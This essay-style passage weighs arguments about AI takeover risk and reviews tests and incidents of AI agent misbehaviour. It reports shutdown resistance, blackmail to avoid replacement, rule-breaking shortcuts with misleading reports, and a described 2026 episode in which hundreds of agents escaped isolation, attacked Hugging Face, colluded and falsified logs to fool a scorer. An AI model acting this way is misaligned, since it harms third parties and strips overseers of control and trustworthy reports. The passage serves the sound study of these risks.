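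The value of cooperating depends partly on the agent's goal. A system with a modest goal could get almost everything it wanted by working for people, so it would have little to gain from a takeover. A paperclip maximiser could earn a share of the world's steel, but people would never willingly hand over all of it.

Superintelligence could also make cooperation more valuable, because a more capable system would produce more for people to share with it. But the system would have to believe people would keep their side of the bargain, even after they no longer needed its help. If it expected them to replace it with a newer model next year, a promise of future rewards might be worth very little to it.

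People might also have to bargain with a system that had already taken some power. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith imagines one that has made so many copies of itself that people couldn't remove them all without shutting down the internet. People might then agree to share power with it. He thinks the situation would be dire by then, and the agreement might not last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reason to increase its share.

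### The exchange over *AI Survival Stories*

In 2025 the journal *Philosophy of AI* published a debate that turned on many of these questions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, examine a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to control their own future. They consider four ways in which humanity might survive:

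- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

They treat these as slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster gets through only if every slice has a hole in the right place. They estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each one fails, given that those before it have failed. Someone with no idea about any of them might put each chance at 50%, which gives a 6.25% chance of destruction. But the same person might treat the four ways of surviving, plus destruction, as five equally likely outcomes, which gives 20%. Someone with no opinion has no reason to prefer either method. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that, for someone in this position, the structure of the model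 makes the probability of destruction higher than it might first appear.

Carlsmith's total may be too low because his list leaves out some routes to catastrophe. This method tends to err in the other direction, since its total will be too high if Cappelen and colleagues have left out a way of surviving. Dung made this point in another contribution to the debate, and Cappelen and colleagues accepted it in principle, though they doubt that they have missed much.

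They had used instrumental convergence as one reason to doubt that the systems' goals would keep us safe, arguing that seizing control of the Earth would help AI systems achieve their goals, whatever those were. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) replies that this argument is too weak to show that AI systems would destroy humanity. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. More capable agents may also have more complicated goals, which could include deferring to people or avoiding violence.

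Svarc says the argument needs a much stronger claim, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk. This is the claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI system's best chance of achieving its goals overall is to pursue power even if doing so destroys humanity. It is close to Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but it concerns what would be best for an agent by its own standards, whereas Thorstad's claim concerns what agents would be likely to do.

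Svarc also compares AI systems with countries. Cappelen and colleagues had argued that AI systems built to serve some people over others would come into serious conflict with people. Svarc says that countries also have long-term goals, favour their own citizens and often come into conflict, but that this alone gives us little reason to think they will destroy humanity. We would want to know how, for instance which weapons they would use and what sort of people would control them. He thinks we should ask for the same detail about AI.

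In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that conflict needn't lead to destruction and that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to wipe us out. But they point out that countries keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only between powers of similar strength. People may have no way to threaten a superintelligent system, in which case, in the terms of the earlier example, its chance of success would be high.

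Countries keep the peace for reasons other than deterrence, however. France could easily occupy Monaco but doesn't, because it would gain little, many French people would be appalled, and other countries would object. But European countries conquered much weaker peoples for centuries, when there was more to gain and fewer people at home objected. So the comparison with countries supports Svarc's point that power alone doesn't lead to destruction, but it offers little reassurance about agents that have much to gain and few scruples.

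Cappelen and colleagues add that they are considering thousands of years, and that countries might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction in that time. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would come to about 4% between now and 2070, close to Carlsmith's original estimate, and about 63% over 1,000 years. Two people who agree about the annual risk could therefore publish very different estimates if they consider different periods. The longer period doesn't show that AI is more dangerous than countries, though, since the same arithmetic applies to both.

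Their other reply is that people may treat AI systems badly, constantly destroying and replacing them, taking the products of their work and frustrating most of their goals. Cooperation would then offer the systems very little, so even a risky bid for power might look worthwhile. This suggests that treating AI systems well enough to give them something to lose could reduce the danger, though it would do little to reduce the danger from a system whose goals people could never accept.

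Cappelen and colleagues need instrumental convergence to lower alignment's chance of success by only a few percentage points, and say they never meant to prove that alignment will fail. If there is a 50% chance that AI systems seek power and self-preservation, a 30% chance that people then treat them very badly, and a 20% chance that the two together lead to catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe by this route is 3%. This answers Svarc's complaint that instrumental convergence doesn't make destruction likely, but it also makes the thesis a much smaller part of the case for doom than it was for Bostrom.

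They also consider a world with many superintelligent systems, some aligned and some not. Suppose each system has a 70% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 70% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 70% of them will be aligned, and if those bargain with the rest instead of fighting, humanity survives with roughly 70% of the resources. Most people would prefer that to a 30% chance of extinction. But the systems might fight, the misaligned ones might be more capable, or a few misaligned systems might be enough to destroy humanity. The calculation also assumes that the systems fail independently. If they all came from the same flawed training method, they might all be misaligned, and none would bargain on humanity's behalf.

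## What tests and incidents with AI agents show

Estimates like Carlsmith's depend on how AI agents will behave, and until recently there were few capable agents to observe. Researchers can now give an agent a job in which disobeying people would be useful and see whether it disobeys. In the summer of 2026, a large group of agents also disobeyed people during a test that was not about disobedience.

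An agent that blocks its off switch has shown shutdown resistance, whatever the cause. This supports the instrumental convergence thesis only if the agent resisted because doing so helped it achieve another goal. That explanation is more likely if the resistance mostly disappears when it stops being useful. Resistance is more worrying if it continues after people have clearly forbidden it. Other explanations must also be less plausible, such as that the agent misunderstood its instructions, treated the situation as a game, or imitated human writing, which includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off.

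### Shutdown during a maths test

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested thirteen models for shutdown resistance. As Thorstad describes the test, each model worked through a list of maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, it received a message that using the command again would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

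Those models had instructions to solve the problems but none to accept a shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues told them to comply with shutdown requests, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other".

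In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda used a similar test to look for the cause. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several versions of the test.

| What the instructions said | How often Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
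| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save work first. With the fully clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, also complied completely over 500 runs.

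Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it often interpreted the shutdown as part of a puzzle. In a third of the runs in which it didn't comply at once, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was the real challenge. That share rose to 89% when the instructions had mentioned shutdown in advance, though there were fewer such runs. A commenter on the study compares the test to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the next key will end the game. Most players would assume they were supposed to find a way around this.

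Google DeepMind concludes that the test is better evidence of a risk of accidents than of models pursuing their own goals. It does not rule out a mild preference for survival, or claim that its wording of the instructions would work in other settings. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even in Google DeepMind's version of the test, so small changes in wording greatly affect the results.

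Palisade agrees that the models were mainly trying to finish their task, and says it never claimed that they wanted survival for its own sake. Its researchers add that someone who searches long enough can probably find wording that removes any particular behaviour. A long search can probably also find wording that produces it, so it matters how long Palisade searched. Its researchers say they found the resistance on roughly their second attempt.

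A model that avoids shutdown so it can finish its maths problems fits the instrumental convergence thesis well, since the thesis doesn't require a survival instinct. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's study, one of the researchers calls this narrow instrumental convergence, because the model's reason for avoiding shutdown comes from the task a user has just set. He contrasts it with a general tendency towards self-preservation, which a model might acquire in training and carry between tasks. He thinks the narrow kind explains all the results.

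A critic in the same discussion replies that the narrow kind is dangerous enough. If almost every task gives an agent reason to avoid shutdown, it can work this out each time without carrying a goal from one task to the next. The critic also doubts that developers can write an instruction against every action that is useful for a task but unwanted. Another participant suspects that a general instruction to obey the user's intent wouldn't have ended the resistance. The person replying concedes this, saying that the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation.

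In terms of the bank robbery example, the clarified instruction raises *c*, the agent's objection to resisting, and leaves *g*, the benefit of resisting, unchanged. The result is therefore compatible with instrumental convergence, but it is encouraging evidence that people could easily outweigh that benefit in those models. If one sentence is enough, developers have an easy way to control them. This method would be much less useful if every temptation needed its own sentence.

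### Blackmail at a fictional company

In the best-known test of this kind, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a model had access to a fictional company's email. It could learn from the messages that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Lynch and colleagues tested sixteen models from several developers and found that some also leaked confidential information.

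Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even when their goal didn't conflict with the company's. Instructions not to do such things made blackmail rarer but didn't end it. Unclear instructions are a less plausible explanation for these results than for Palisade's.

But role-play is a more serious possibility. The emails contained little besides a secret and a deadline, a setup familiar from thrillers, so the model may have guessed what was supposed to happen next. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and left the model few other options, and that they knew of no such case in real use.

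Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that it was being tested. One might expect the opposite if it had only been playing along with a story. But what a model writes about its situation doesn't reliably show what it has inferred. If models do behave better when they recognise a test, an obviously artificial test could make them look safer than they are.

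### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. The best evidence on their successors comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gave ten models seven jobs of the kind a company might hand to a remote assistant. Each job had an approved method and a tempting shortcut. The instructions didn't point out the shortcut, so the model had to find it among the files and tools on the computer.

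| Job | Approved way | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Get an audit report to pass | Reconcile the accounts | Move funds into a restricted reserve |
| Keep a cloud service within budget | Scale it down or ask for an extension | Take another team's credits |
| Submit a computing job by a deadline | Use the assigned account | Use an account with more privileges |
| Release software during maintenance | Pause if maintenance blocks the release | Override the maintenance controls |
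| Save an AI training run before cost controls end it | Export it or ask for more time | Disable the cost controls |
| Finish analyses before a computer is retired | Submit them with the official tool | Tamper with the computer's shutdown |
| Answer support requests and hand over to the next shift | Use the official queue | Leave hidden notes for later sessions |

Some of these shortcuts resemble items on Bostrom's list. An agent that takes credits acquires resources, and one that tampers with the shutdown of the computer it works on keeps that computer running. Others, such as using the wrong account, are closer to ordinary rule-breaking, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues include them for comparison.

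A program checked the state of the computer afterwards to see whether the model had taken the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on the model's own account. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran every job in eight versions that differed in a few controlled ways, to separate instrumental behaviour from mistakes. A model that takes a shortcut because it is useful should take it less often when it isn't, while a model that misreads the rules has no such reason to change.

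They ran each combination of model, job and version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table breaks these down by version, with 210 runs each. The counts for the ordinary version (4) and the blocked one (37) come directly from the study, and the others are calculated from the total and the differences it reports.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
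|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved way open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but with a vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut forbidden, job described as critical | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, job described as critical in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved way blocked | 37 |

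The models took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it wasn't, which is fairly direct evidence that they took it partly because it was useful. Blocking the approved method had the largest effect, raising the rate from about 2% to nearly 18%.

But the 18 cases in which the models had permission weren't disobedience, and in another 14 the rule was vague. The other 54 cases came from the 1,050 runs with a clear rule against the shortcut, and 37 of those 54 were in the version that gave the models no approved way to finish. When the rule was clear and the models had an approved way to finish, they took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or about 2%.

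Describing the job as critical made no difference. The approved way was open in these versions, and whenever it was open the models finished the job 98.9% of the time. A shortcut could therefore hardly improve the chance of success, however much success mattered. For that reason the result seems to be only weak evidence against the theory, even though the agent in the earlier numerical example blocked its off switch once the task became twice as important. A better test would describe the job as critical and also block the approved way.

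Google's Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2%. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, never took it, but each had only 168 runs. A model that took the shortcut 1% of the time would still have about an 18% chance of never taking it in 168 runs.

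The differences between models fit Thorstad's distinction between what is useful to an agent and what it will pursue. All ten models had the same shortcut available. In one run, GPT-5.5 was 500 credits short after trying everything the rules allowed. It reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In the same situation, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later.

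Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used three AI models to help review the records of all 86 cases, and found evidence of a deliberate shortcut, rather than confusion, in 83. In the other three, the checking program had apparently misclassified harmless actions. The tested models had tried the approved way first in 74 of the 83 cases, and in 69 they had opened a document stating the rule or boundary before they acted. Opening a document doesn't prove that a model understood it, but some clearly did. In a follow-up test, Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed a transfer to respect the ban on taking other teams' credits, then decided that the other team's credits were an internal resource and took them again.

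Some models also gave misleading reports. For example, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat such reports as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

The follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three jobs with the most cases, and blocked the approved way each time. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models in the instructions to report problems instead of breaking rules, spelling out the particular rule in the instructions, and providing an official way to report being stuck that counted as finishing the job. With the reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from taking the shortcut in seven of nine runs to none, but Gemini 3 Flash only went from six to four.

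Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that the model suspected a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and it took the shortcut in just one of those. They can't rule out that models suspected a test in other runs without writing it down. The jobs were also short and involved no real people, and none of the ten models is among the flagships that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in November 2026.

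Other recent tests mostly fit the same pattern, in which the rate of misbehavior depends on how strongly the test encourages it. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a March 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues set up realistic situations in which models could preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. It found low rates of scheming, but the rates changed greatly with short passages in the instructions that encouraged the model to act more like an agent. PropensityBench, a test from November 2025, put models under pressure in simulations with dangerous tools and found that they often chose those tools. The studies count different things, so their rates aren't comparable.

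### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

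OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

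Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They soon worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but believed the scoring program would check the record of their actions and fail them for getting an answer the wrong way. So they tried to find out exactly how the program worked and how to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues there.

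Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
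| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60% of them was to learn about the scoring, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. Small (2026), writing for Entrepreneur, reports OpenAI's own explanation that the models were searching for answers to cheat on the test. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended.

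The agents understood what people wanted. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. But over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

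The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained small falsifications. They nearly always did this to fool the automatic scoring. The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but rarely about hiding anything from people.

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Claude models have broken into other organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that the models breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests.

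### Reward-seeking or instrumental convergence

A system is reward-seeking if it pursues a high score for its own sake, whatever the score was supposed to measure. OpenAI called what happened "reward hacking", which suggests that the agents were reward-seeking. This explanation is compatible with instrumental convergence, which concerns how the agents pursued their goal rather than what the goal was. Similarly, a student whose goal is a good mark might steal a key to the examiner's office because it would help.

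Both explanations therefore probably apply to the incident. Most of the agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score, and to do so they gathered information, access and tools useful for many other purposes. Two-thirds of the sample showed interest in shared infrastructure or in passwords and keys, which is close to what Bostrom calls resource acquisition.

The incident is weaker evidence that agents with different final goals would do the same. Nearly all the agents were trying to pass the same kind of test, although they were attacking many different programs. The 700 agents also read each other's messages, gave each other assignments and joined projects that were already under way, so one agent's idea could account for the behaviour of hundreds. And their job was already hacking, which made hacking a more obvious means than it would be for an agent that books hotels.

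Some agents also gave up their own chance of a good score. Agents could learn about the scoring by trying something that might crash their own run, and those that had nearly used up their budgets volunteered to do it or came under pressure from others. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then reasoned that its chance of passing was already close to zero and that sacrifice was "rational". Another agent proposed a risky way of getting information but removed it from its own submission because the benefit didn't justify the risk to its task.

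Agents that care only about their own score wouldn't usually help others when doing so harms themselves. These agents may have adopted the group's success as a goal. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, which could also explain the behavior. In either case, the agents didn't put their own survival above everything else. This fits Bostrom's point that an agent has less reason to preserve itself if others are working towards the same goal.

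An AI agent's willingness to stop is only mildly reassuring. Some agents passed on what they had learned as their own runs were ending, so switching off one of them would not have ended its project, and being willing to stop does not make such an agent corrigible.

If cheating had earned high scores in training, the agents might have been repeating what had worked, without much new reasoning about how to reach their goals. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical account, the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the attack, and OpenAI considers it a failure of alignment as much as of security. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, a question outside the scope of this investigation.

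Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They didn't have time to check the classification of motives closely, and they can't rule out that the model misled them. The broad findings are better supported than the percentages because they also rest on messages and reasoning that the team read themselves.

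### From tests to catastrophe

Thorstad objects to using this kind of evidence in the argument for catastrophe. He sets out the reasoning as follows:

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. So, without substantial intervention, some future systems probably will too.
3. So, without substantial intervention, some future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

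He doesn't expect critics to dispute the first two lines. His objection is to the step from the second to the third, and he gives four reasons for it, using Palisade's study as his example:

- The models in the test were not about to cause a catastrophe, or any significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the trouble came from Grok 4, and the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
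- Clearer instructions removed the resistance in the models that Google DeepMind tested.

His point about Grok 4 holds only for the versions with clearer instructions, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted just as much without them. The evidence from 2026 both weakens and strengthens the rest of his case. The findings no longer come from just one study and one task, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into a real company's systems although they knew this was out of bounds. But *Instrumental Choices* found that most of its models rarely broke clear rules, two never did, and simple changes to the instructions helped a good deal.

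The Hugging Face attack is also stronger evidence that AI agents disobey than that they resist shutdown. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended many of the agents' runs at once on 12 July, including those of the main coordinators. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, some noted that their access had stopped working and waited. A system determined to keep its operators from stopping it would presumably have prepared for such interruptions.

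Defenders can reply that early signs are the only evidence anyone will get beforehand. Nobody can safely test whether an agent would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe, so people who wait for that evidence before becoming concerned will always be too late. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack is a major warning shot and might be the last. A reader of her post suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and hiding information helped. That explanation is itself a good description of instrumental convergence, though it doesn't imply that the system had any goal beyond the task.

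The reply shows that we have to reason from early signs, but not how much they should change our estimates. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that very capable agents will generally put their own goals before people's objections. If she thinks an attack like this one was three times as likely to happen by now if that is true than if it is false, her estimate should rise to 25%. If she also thinks the good records of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are twice as likely if it is false than if it is true, her estimate should fall back to about 14%. Counting only the attack would have left her estimate too high, at 25%, and waiting for proof would have left it at 10%.

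Good behaviour in current models is probably weaker evidence than it seems, since they may recognise some tests and have less to gain from disobedience than a superintelligent system would. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that an agent may have to be quite capable before it resists at all. But these reasons can't explain away every test in which a model behaved well. If capability were all that mattered, the most capable models should have taken the most shortcuts, but GPT-5.5 took none.

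How much evidence we need also depends on what we would do with it. Giving an agent clear instructions about shutdown and an official way to report that it is stuck has little downside, so even weak evidence justifies both. Training agents to be neutral about how long they run could make them less useful, as Thorstad points out, and a ban on superintelligence would give up whatever good it might do, so these tests alone are not enough to justify either.
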